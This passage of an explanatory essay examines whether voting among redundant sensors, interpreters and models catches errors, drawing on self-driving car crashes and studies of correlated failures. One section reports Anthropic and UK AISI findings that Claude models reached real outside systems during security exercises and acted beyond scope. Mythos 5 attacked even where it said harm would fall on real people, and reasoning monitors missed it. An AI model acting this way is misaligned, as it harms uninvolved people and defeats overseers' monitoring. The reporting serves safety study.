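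The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian just before the impact, so the software lacked some of the data it needed. But a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. It also had a record of losing track of a pedestrian right beside the car moments before, but it inferred nothing from that. This was a failure of comprehension, because the software had readings of a person under the car and did not work out what they meant.

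A vote might have made things worse. The lidar had a poor view and the camera had a good one, so a majority rule that counted "nothing detected" as a vote could have overruled the camera. The check that stopped the car was more like the analytical redundancy that compares a gyroscope with the wheel speeds. As the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph, while the car never exceeded 7.7 mph. The software detected the wheel slip but never identified its cause, and it responded by entering a restricted mode and bringing the car to a gradual stop. Otherwise the car might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

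### Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023

The third case caused no injuries, but it is the closest thing to a controlled experiment because the same error happened twice. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A self-driving Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

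Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as a possible wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo did not explain how the prediction went wrong. An ordinary vehicle goes roughly where its wheels point, and a towed one normally follows directly behind the tow truck. This pickup did neither, because its rear axle was turned and it travelled persistently off to one side. A prediction based on how vehicles usually move would have put it in the wrong place.

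This was a failure of projection. Comprehension may have failed too, if the software did not register that the truck was towing the pickup, but we can't tell from Waymo's account. The account also doesn't mention the sensors, so the evidence that they worked is indirect. Waymo named only the forecast as defective and corrected it with new software alone.

The second car had its own complete set of sensors and approached the pickup at a different time and place. In a vote on readings, that is about as much redundancy as a designer could ask for. It made no difference, because both cars ran the same software. Waymo estimated that the defect was present in all 444 cars covered by the recall. At Perpignan the common cause had reached two sensors out of three, whereas here it reached every car in the group. (Whether another developer's software would have made the same mistake is a separate question.)

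### Software agents that discounted the evidence

The same kind of error can occur without physical sensors. A language-model agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, so the outputs serve as its readings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises against fictional targets and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agents therefore started with one piece of false information and then received a great deal of accurate information that contradicted it.

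Anthropic was most concerned about a model called Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated for most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. To test whether the evidence was too subtle, Anthropic showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of actions, described the output as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. After finding several real internet domains, the model wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

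Almost any evidence can be consistent with an interpretation like that, because more realistic output can be explained as a better simulation. Mythos 5 kept its first label and interpreted all later evidence to fit it. Uber's software had the opposite weakness, because it discarded its earlier information about the woman each time it changed her label.

In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model did test whether the internet it had reached was real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. When Anthropic reran this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. A majority vote among three independent reruns would have been wrong about 84% of the time.

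Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly recognised that it had reached a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic replayed the run with changes to the evidence:

- With the record unchanged, the model went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays.
- With an added record showing that the business was years old, the figure was about 67%. The model already treated the company as real, so this told it nothing new.
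- With a notice on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, it fell to about 23%, and nearly all of that was reading without changing anything.
- With a note from the operator prohibiting access, it fell to zero.

The notice and the note corrected the wrong interpretation, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly, which suggests that the interpretation was a large part of the cause.

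The evidence on Mythos 5 is less clear. In July, Anthropic first said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, which would make the incidents straightforward cases of wrong interpretation. In September, after reading the model's reasoning more closely, replaying the run with altered evidence and examining the model's internal activity, it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model wrote. In replays from one decision point, when the signs of a real system were stronger, the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan every time, and even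 then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to the same wrong conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on the system's own account of its surroundings can repeat the error it is supposed to detect.

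A separate incident casts more doubt on wrong interpretation as the explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 through a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute then replayed the scenario in a simulation, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

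This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit statement stopped the original plan, though differences in the scenarios and wording may account for it. The target in any such replay also really is simulated, so a model that disregards the statement could be right to do so. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) make that excuse less convincing in the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results in other companies' models were similar but less pronounced.

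If the model attacks even when it describes the harm correctly, correcting its interpretation will not prevent the attack. A monitor for wrong interpretations could have prevented most of what Opus 4.7 did, but supplying the right interpretation made no measurable difference in the institute's replays.

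## Why can interpretations not be voted on as readings are?

Voting on readings works if the sensors measure the same quantity, the designers know how far healthy sensors can differ, faults are mostly independent, and most sensors are right at any moment. All four assumptions hold less well for interpretations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that a conventional control system reads its state directly from sensors, whereas a self-driving car has to build its world model by reasoning backwards from effects (an image) to causes (the objects in front of the camera). This is harder because different causes can produce the same image.

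Engineers still have good reason to want a vote. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk from a project of the international fault-tolerant computing group IFIP Working Group 10.4, Lala (2021) estimated how often a car's perception could miss a person and still be no more dangerous than a human driver. In easy conditions, with ten safety-critical decisions an hour, the limit is about 5.5 misses in 100 million decisions. Lala put an excellent miss rate for machine learning at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If three interpreters each missed 1 in 10,000 and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 3 × (1/10,000)² of the time, or 3 in 100 million, which would meet the limit.

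Lala cautioned that, although a mix of sensors works well for detecting obstacles, classification, the step that relies most on machine learning, is "not as amenable to dissimilar redundancy" (redundancy between different kinds of parts). One likely reason is that the sensors overlap less at this step. A camera, a lidar and a radar can all detect an object in the road, but only the camera records whether a traffic light is red.

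### Different ways of dividing up a scene

Three airspeed sensors deliver one number each, so it is obvious what to compare. Interpreters deliver lists of objects, and the lists can differ in length. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the heads of the driving-technology company Mobileye, mentions a "truck and trailer" problem, in which the same vehicle could count as one object or two, and streets that could have one lane or two. In each case, both answers may be correct.

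Before comparing two lists, a computer has to decide which entries refer to the same thing. The usual test divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts the boxes as a match if the result is at least half. Suppose one system reports a single vehicle 16 metres long, and another reports a 6-metre truck and a 9-metre trailer with a metre between them. Seen from the side, with all the boxes equally high, the trailer's box covers 56% of the long one and the truck's covers 38%. The trailer therefore matches the whole vehicle, and the truck counts as an object that only one system found. The comparison produces a disagreement about whether the truck exists, although both systems registered it.

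The position of a lane is also hard to vote on. If three systems each draw the lane as a curve, no two curves will be identical, and Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz note that a majority is not defined for such a question. Taking the middle value at each distance ahead produces a single curve, but where the original curves cross, the result switches from one system's lane to another's and may have a bend that none of the three curves has.

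### Agreement depends on meaning

A designer can set a tolerance of a few knots for airspeed readings, but there is no such distance between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Whether the difference matters depends on what the car is about to do. At 80 metres, the car may need to brake gently for either. Compatible labels can also require opposite actions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an object that one system classifies as a cardboard box, which the car may drive over, and another as an unidentified and possibly hazardous obstruction, which it should avoid. A check for contradictory labels would not catch this disagreement, because a box is an obstruction.

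Forecasts can be compared in metres, but how close two forecasts must be to count as agreeing varies. *ModeSeq* (2024), which merges the predicted paths of several models, uses distance thresholds that depend on the road user's speed, then multiplies them by 1.5 for vehicles and 1.4 for pedestrians and cyclists. The software must therefore classify the road user before it can judge whether two forecasts agree. If the systems classify the road user differently, it isn't clear which threshold applies. The merging also improved some measures of accuracy but worsened others, so the best threshold depends on what the designer wants from the forecast.

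Persistence timers are also less suited to interpretations than to readings. Ignoring a brief deviation in airspeed is usually safe, but when a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps off it, the correct interpretation changes in a fraction of a second. A timer long enough to suppress flickering labels would also delay recognition of that change.

### Causes that no sensor measures

Three healthy airspeed sensors agree because they are all exposed to the same airflow. Three forecasts of where a driver will turn cannot agree for that kind of reason, because the turn has not happened yet and so has not influenced any of them. *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (Ettinger, Goel et al., 2024), a Waymo study, attributes the range of possible paths to people's "unobserved internal state". An indicator light or a drift towards one side is evidence of an intention, but some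 drivers do not indicate and others change their minds. If three forecasters agree, it is because they worked from the same history with similar assumptions.

Missing information limits what even perfect forecasters can achieve in a vote. Suppose 30% of cars turn left at a junction, the rest turn right, and nothing visible beforehand distinguishes them. Three ideal forecasters, each asked for one path, will all predict a right turn, and all three will be wrong 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. The vote is still wrong 30% of the time because all three forecasters lack the same information, and building them differently cannot supply it.

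### Three forecasts at a fork

Suppose a car ahead is nearing a fork with a concrete barrier between the two branches. Three programs forecast how far it will be from the centre of the approach road three seconds from now. Their answers are 4 metres left, 4 metres right and 3.5 metres right.

The mean of the first two is zero, which puts the other car on the barrier, where no driver would intend to go. The mean of all three, about 1.2 metres right, is hardly better. The middle value, 3.5 metres right, is at least on a road, but it discards the left branch. If the self-driving car is about to take that branch, its planner has to account for the possibility that the other car will be there, even if the probability is well below a half.

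Discarding the outlying reading makes sense because the aircraft has only one airspeed. At the fork, however, all three forecasts may be reasonable, and the program that predicted the left branch may be the only one that gave weight to a slight drift to the left. A procedure like the A330's would find this program's forecast 7.5 metres from the middle value and, if the difference lasted, reject the program for the rest of the journey.

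Practical forecasters each predict several possible paths, which makes voting even harder. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the paths from separately trained networks do not correspond to one another. Path 1 may be a left turn in one network and hard braking in another, so averaging the two produces a manoeuvre that neither predicted. *MultiPath++* (2021) had already contrasted this with single numbers and class labels, which have well-known methods for combining outputs. Grouping similar paths before averaging is only a partial solution. *Multi-modal Motion Prediction using Temporal Ensembling with Learning-based Aggregation* (2024) tried it on forecasts from successive moments and found that it sometimes reduced accuracy, particularly when the road user actually went straight.

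### What a single outcome can show

A few seconds later the car has taken one branch, but the system still cannot tell from that one outcome which forecaster was wrong. Suppose that 70% of cars go right at this fork. Forecaster A gives 70% to the right branch and 30% to the left, while forecaster B gives 95% and 5%, so A is well calibrated and B is overconfident. If the next car goes left, A will have given that outcome only 30%, even though no better forecast was possible from the same information. Seven times out of ten the car will go right, and a judgement based on that car alone would favour B because B gave a higher probability to what happened.

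The difference only emerges over many cars. Suppose seven of the next ten go right and three go left:

- A gave this sequence a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022.
- B gave it 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or about 0.00009.

The sequence was about 25 times more probable according to A, which is fairly strong evidence against B.

*Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (2025) describes a similar method that runs while the car is driving. It combines several forecasters and continually adjusts each one's weight according to the probability that forecaster gave to where the road user then went. Tong, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks on data from Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas and added a rule-based forecaster. On data from Pittsburgh and a separate Lyft collection, the combination performed about as well as the best single forecaster or better, without anyone having to know beforehand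 which one that was.

A poorly chosen score can reward overconfidence. The basic version in Tong and colleagues adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. At our fork, the overconfident forecaster B would then get 7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.05 = 6.8 points and A only 5.8. Any such score can also be computed only after the event, so it can show that a forecaster has been unreliable in this city, but not whether its forecast for the car now approaching the fork is wrong.

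### How an error can confirm itself

Voting also works better on readings because an airspeed probe's measurement doesn't affect what other probes measure or what it measures next. But comprehension and projection influence each other, so a mistake in one can cause a mistake in the other that seems to confirm the first.

Suppose a car's software assigns a 60% probability that a stationary van is parked and 40% that it is waiting in traffic. It forecasts that the van will stay where it is. A tenth of a second later the van hasn't moved, so the software treats the correct forecast as support for "parked" and raises the odds of that label by a fifth. After ten such cycles, or one second, the odds have grown from 1.5 to about 9.3, and the probability from 60% to 90%. But a waiting van would also have stayed still for that second, so the correct forecasts are not evidence that the van is parked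 rather than waiting.

The effect is stronger if the forecast also determines where the software looks. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a world model that guides where the lane detector starts searching for markings. This saves computing time and makes detection more reliable when the model is right. But if the model has the lane in the wrong place, the detector may find an old marking or a strip of tar there and report it as the lane. Similarly, software that predicts a van will stay parked may devote little processing to it and miss the indicator light that would have corrected the label.

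The car's own actions can make a forecast come true even when the interpretation behind it is wrong. Some forecasters take the car's plan into account, and Ullrich and colleagues note that this tends to make the car drive more aggressively. Suppose the software wrongly judges that a driver at a junction is willing to wait, and forecasts that the driver will give way if the car pulls out. The car pulls out, and the driver gives way as forecast, but only by braking hard to avoid a crash.

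A vote among successive interpretations can therefore fail even when every cycle uses fresh readings. *Multi-modal Motion Prediction using Temporal Ensembling with Learning-based Aggregation* presents a method that feeds information from earlier forecasts into later ones so that they can confirm each other. This compensates for a mistake at a single moment, but it also confirms a mistake that lasts for several moments.

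### Comparing outputs by meaning

Defenders of redundancy can reply that interpretations can still be compared by their meaning instead of their exact values. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes double and triple redundancy based on such comparisons. Two correct runs of an object detector may differ slightly, so the proposal compares what the results mean, for instance whether each run detects an object with enough confidence, instead of requiring identical results. The software makes the runs differ by changing the input in a small way that should not alter the right answer, such as adding a little random noise. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain DIVRED* describes a tool that does this for images and video.

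Such a scheme can catch hardware faults and mistakes that depend on the fine detail of one image. It is unlikely to help when a network has no category for a cargo bike, because adding noise doesn't create one.

Using different networks gives more variety. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran up to five detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They matched detections that had the same label and overlapped by at least half. They then applied three rules, keeping objects reported by any detector, by at least half of the detectors, or by all of them. The scores below are mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

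| Number of detectors | Keep if any reported it | Keep if at least half did | Keep if all did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Voting can improve detection modestly, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. The best vote beat the best single detector, which scored 0.588, by only 0.021. Adding the fifth detector, which was the weakest, made every rule worse.

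Nagao and Machida also calculated the most that any rule could achieve. In an average image, the first detector got 19% of the objects wrong, counting both those it missed and those it invented. All five detectors were wrong on only 4%. No vote can recover that 4%, because no detector has the right answer. A rule could in principle recover all of the other 15 points, but only by picking a detector that was right every time they disagreed.

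Matching by label is dangerous because it can delete a real object. Suppose three detectors find the same person with a bicycle and label her "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "unknown", respectively. Since the labels differ, the rule treats these as three objects with one vote each, and a majority rule deletes all three. A designer can avoid this by voting first on whether the object exists and then on its label.

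Matching objects leaves out how they relate to each other, which is harder to fix. In the Phoenix collisions, two systems could have agreed that there was a tow truck and a pickup, yet both missed that one was pulling the other. Comparing such relations would require a list of the ones that matter, and the designers would have had to think to include towing at an angle.

### Pooling forecasts instead of voting

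For forecasts there is a better alternative to a vote, which is to keep everything. Ettinger and colleagues combine forecasters by taking a weighted sum of their probabilities:

q(s) = w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s) + … + wₖpₖ(s)

Here s is a possible path, pₖ(s) is the probability that forecaster k gives it, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the three programs at the fork together give the left branch a probability of one third and the right branch two thirds. The combined forecast puts no probability on the barrier and still shows the planner that the left branch may be occupied. *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization* (2024) pools candidate paths in the same way, but *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) lists other systems that still use averaging, majority voting or thresholds.

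Pooling improves forecasts somewhat. On a public Waymo benchmark, 20 networks together raised mean average precision from 0.412 to 0.446, although the error in the final position grew slightly, from 1.126 to 1.137 metres. Running 20 networks takes 20 times the computation, too much for a car, so Ettinger and colleagues trained one small network to imitate the pool. It kept much of the gain (0.438) at 1.36 times the original computation. But with only one network running, any warning that disagreement among the 20 might have given is lost.

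Even the full pool is a poor detector of errors. If one forecaster gives 90% to the left branch and two give 10%, the pool gives about 37%, just as it would if all three independently arrived at 37%. The planner receives the same number in both cases, although at least one forecaster is probably badly wrong in the first and there may be nothing wrong in the second. To tell these cases apart, a monitor would have to examine the separate forecasts before they are merged. The pool also can't contain a path that none of the forecasters included, and its weights reflect how many forecasters favour a branch rather than how many drivers take it.

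### Voting on a yes-or-no question

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask a question with only two possible answers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes three subsystems, based on different technologies, that vote on whether the situation is dangerous. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a related design in BMW's Personal Pilot L3. Each sensor channel works out its own safety constraint, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of them. Requiring two violations reduces both needless emergency stops and missed obstacles.

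Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz extend the idea to questions such as where the lane is. A primary system proposes a lane, a guardian checks only whether the proposal is valid, and a fallback system supplies another if the guardian rejects it. The output is wrong only if at least two of the three systems are wrong. If the three fail independently, the combination is exactly as reliable as a two-out-of-three vote on readings.

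These designs recover much of voting's benefit for the car's decision. They don't establish which interpretation of the scene is right, and the yes-or-no answer still depends on an interpretation. Uber's software placed the woman in Tempe outside the car's path for most of the approach, so a channel that used its forecast would have reported no danger.

Voting also requires the channels to fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the probability that the vote misses a danger at no more than 3cp², where p is the highest miss rate of any subsystem and c is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than chance would predict. If p is 1 in 10,000 and errors are independent, c is 1 and the limit is 3 in 100 million. If joint failures are a hundred times more common than chance would predict, the limit rises to 3 in a million, far above the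 rate that Lala calculated for matching a human driver.

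## Do separately built interpreters make separate mistakes?

Engineers first studied how often separately built parts fail together in ordinary software. Three copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so a vote among them can't correct a programming error. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that the teams are expected to make different mistakes, so when one program fails the others should still be right. This is a form of *diversity*, the practice of building redundant parts differently so that they are less likely to fail together.

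Some early systems used pairs of programs. Airbus used two to control the A310's wing slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement between them disconnected the system. Swedish State Railways used two for the signals around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the lights red. Both systems responded safely to disagreements, but neither could detect a mistake that the two programs shared.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

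In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

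The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average was about 700 failures in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together. The distance between the universities made no visible difference. One program from California failed on all 323 cases that one from Virginia failed on. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case.

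About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line both when the angle between them is 0 degrees and when it is 180. The specification was clear on both points, so Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods.

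Voting would still have helped a good deal. The published counts imply that a vote among three programs picked at random would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, while the average single program failed 19 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 case in a million.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others, which weakens the objection that students are not professionals. The researchers warned in the original paper that the result may not extend to other tasks, but later evidence suggests that it often does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and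 colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite further experiments, including one based on a programming contest with thousands of entrants. They conclude that diversity makes failure ten to a hundred times less likely on average, which is usually a much smaller improvement than if the programs failed independently.

### Some inputs are harder than others

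A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write from one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If we pick two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

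P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. It can't be negative, so separately written programs fail together at least as often, on average, as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

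Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all possible programs to fail, and that the other 99% cause none to fail.

- One program fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs.
- Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25% of inputs. Independence predicts 0.005², or 0.0025%, which is a hundred times lower.
- On a hard input, a majority of three programs fails with probability 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5. The vote therefore fails on 0.5% of all inputs, exactly as often as one program.

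Whether more programs help depends on how hard the hard inputs are:

| Share of programs that a hard input defeats | One program fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.028% | 0.009% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.68% |

Each extra pair of programs makes the vote more reliable on inputs that fewer than half of the programs get wrong, and less reliable on inputs that more than half get wrong, as with sensors that are wrong more often than right. The second case could easily arise with interpretations. If most forecasting programs would misjudge a pickup that a truck is towing at an angle, as Waymo's did in Phoenix, a vote among five of them would be less likely to be right than one program alone.

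The shortfall can be large even when no input is that hard. Eckhardt and Lee worked out an example in which no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A designer who assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate that five are enough to keep the system below one failure in a billion inputs, but it would need seventeen.

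### Requiring different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team draws on the same stock of methods, so the same inputs tend to be hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to projects that require the teams to work in different ways. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this *forced diversity*. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B, and the formula becomes:

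P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because the covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, Littlewood concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity may in theory do even better than independence.

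Suppose that, in the earlier example, 1% of inputs are hard for method A and a different 1% are hard for method B, so the two programs never fail together. If instead a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.025% of inputs. That is a tenth of the rate for two programs built with the same method, but still ten times the rate if their failures were independent.

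A car might come close to this by identifying objects separately from camera images and from lidar points. Someone in dark clothes at night is hard to make out in a camera image but not in lidar data, because the lidar supplies its own light. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a bus may fool the camera software, but the lidar shows a flat surface. Other inputs are likely to be hard for both, such as a person pushing a bicycle, who has an unusual outline in either kind of data.

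The methods have to differ substantially. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause coincident failures. Choosing the best way to divide several methods among three voters is also hard. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to do this for some systems in which one correct program is enough, but for two-out-of-three votes they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can check in practice.

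### Neural networks with the same input

Two neural networks may differ in their training data, their design and the random values from which training starts. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) varied all three in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They trained some pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and others to classify small photographs of animals and machines, then measured the correlation between each pair's errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two networks always fail together.

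Pairs with the same training data, design and type of starting values had correlations of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 on the photographs. When all three differed, the correlations fell only to 0.58 and 0.65, and nearly all of this reduction came from changing the training data.

A correlation of 0.58 is high. The most diverse pair of letter networks each got about 10% of letters wrong. When one network was wrong, the other was wrong too about 62% of the time, against 10% if their errors had been independent. The overlap was greatest where the networks were most confident. On the eighth of the letters about which a pair was least uncertain, almost every error was a joint one. (Some of these may be letters that a person labelled wrongly in the first place.)

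Gottschalk and colleagues also trained the networks to differ by adding a penalty when one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but mainly because the networks made more mistakes, with their average individual accuracy falling from 91% to about 72%.

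Tests on traffic signs gave a similar result. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), trained three well-known network designs on photographs of German signs. Each network got between 4% and 8% of the 12,630 test images wrong. On average, the more accurate network in a pair also got about 44% of the less accurate network's errors wrong. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 5%.

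The paper gives a formula for voting with dependent errors. With this much overlap, the formula implies that a majority of the three networks would be wrong on about 5.9% of signs, compared with 6.3% for the average network. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula treats the three networks as equally accurate. The paper lists a much lower error rate, 1.1%, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula and is almost exactly what independent errors would give.

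### Different views of the same object

Giving the networks different inputs worked much better than varying their design. In another experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and showed each of five networks the digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24. Individually, the networks were right about 75% of the time on average, but adding up the probabilities they gave each digit produced the right answer 89% of the time. Combining five networks that all received the same picture of a letter raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%.

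The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the networks with different views were less accurate to begin with and had more room to improve. Their errors weren't independent either, since at least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, and independent errors would have given 90%. Recognising a digit is also far easier than interpreting a street, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the result agrees with Littlewood and Miller's model, since a digit that is hard to read from one angle may be easy to read from another.

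### Votes against damaged networks

Multi-version perception has had its most striking successes in simulated driving. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) simulated a car following another vehicle on a single-lane road. The car detected objects with three sizes of one network design. To imitate hardware faults and cyberattacks, they randomly altered some of the networks' internal values, then ran each combination ten times.

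| Networks in use | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One damaged | 9 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5 or 7, depending on the networks |
| Three damaged | 8 |

Two healthy networks reliably outvoted a damaged one. To keep most of the networks healthy, the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues also reloaded them one at a time from a safe copy while the car was driving. The simulated damage accumulated within seconds. Over eight routes with five runs each, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs without regular reloading, and in none when it reloaded a network every three seconds. The researchers also tried longer intervals on one route, where the car collided in three of five runs with nine seconds between reloads.

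These experiments are good evidence that voting protects against damage to one network, but they provide little evidence about wrong interpretations, because the healthy networks never caused a collision, even alone. The damage was also random and separate for each network, which is close to the independence that voting requires. If all three healthy networks had lacked a category for cargo bikes, none would have been outvoted, and reloading them would have restored the same gap.

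### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made N-version programming much cheaper, because they can write many versions of a program for little more than the cost of one. Shape of Code notes that people have begun to experiment with this. A designer can also ask several models the same question and take a vote. Either way, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

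*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public collections of test questions and a task screening job applicants. On one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time.

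Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than its list of companies suggests. Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, since accurate models will also agree on the right answer when the official answer is wrong. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study, so the 60% is evidence of the problem but not a measurement of current systems.

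When two models fail on the same question, it matters for a vote whether they also give the same wrong answer. If three models give three different answers, there is no majority, and the system at least has a sign of trouble. If two of them give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third, as the frozen sensors did at Perpignan. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that research on character recognition in the 1990s had already found this distinction important for neural networks.

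### Why the benefit is hard to prove

A designer who wants interpreters to fail separately probably gains most by giving them different evidence, such as data from another type of sensor or another viewpoint. Different training data helps somewhat, and a different network design seems to help little unless the evidence or training data also differs. The designer still can't predict from this how reliable a particular combination will be. The models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written. A particular pair may do much better than average if its programs happen to fail on different hard inputs, or much worse if they fail on the same ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed this research in *Modeling software design diversity* and judged that diversity brings some gain, but that the size of the gain in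 a given system remains hard to evaluate.

Testing the pair directly is the obvious solution, but it takes an enormous amount of data when failures are rare. Gottschalk and colleagues show why with a simple approximation. If two interpreters each fail with a small probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

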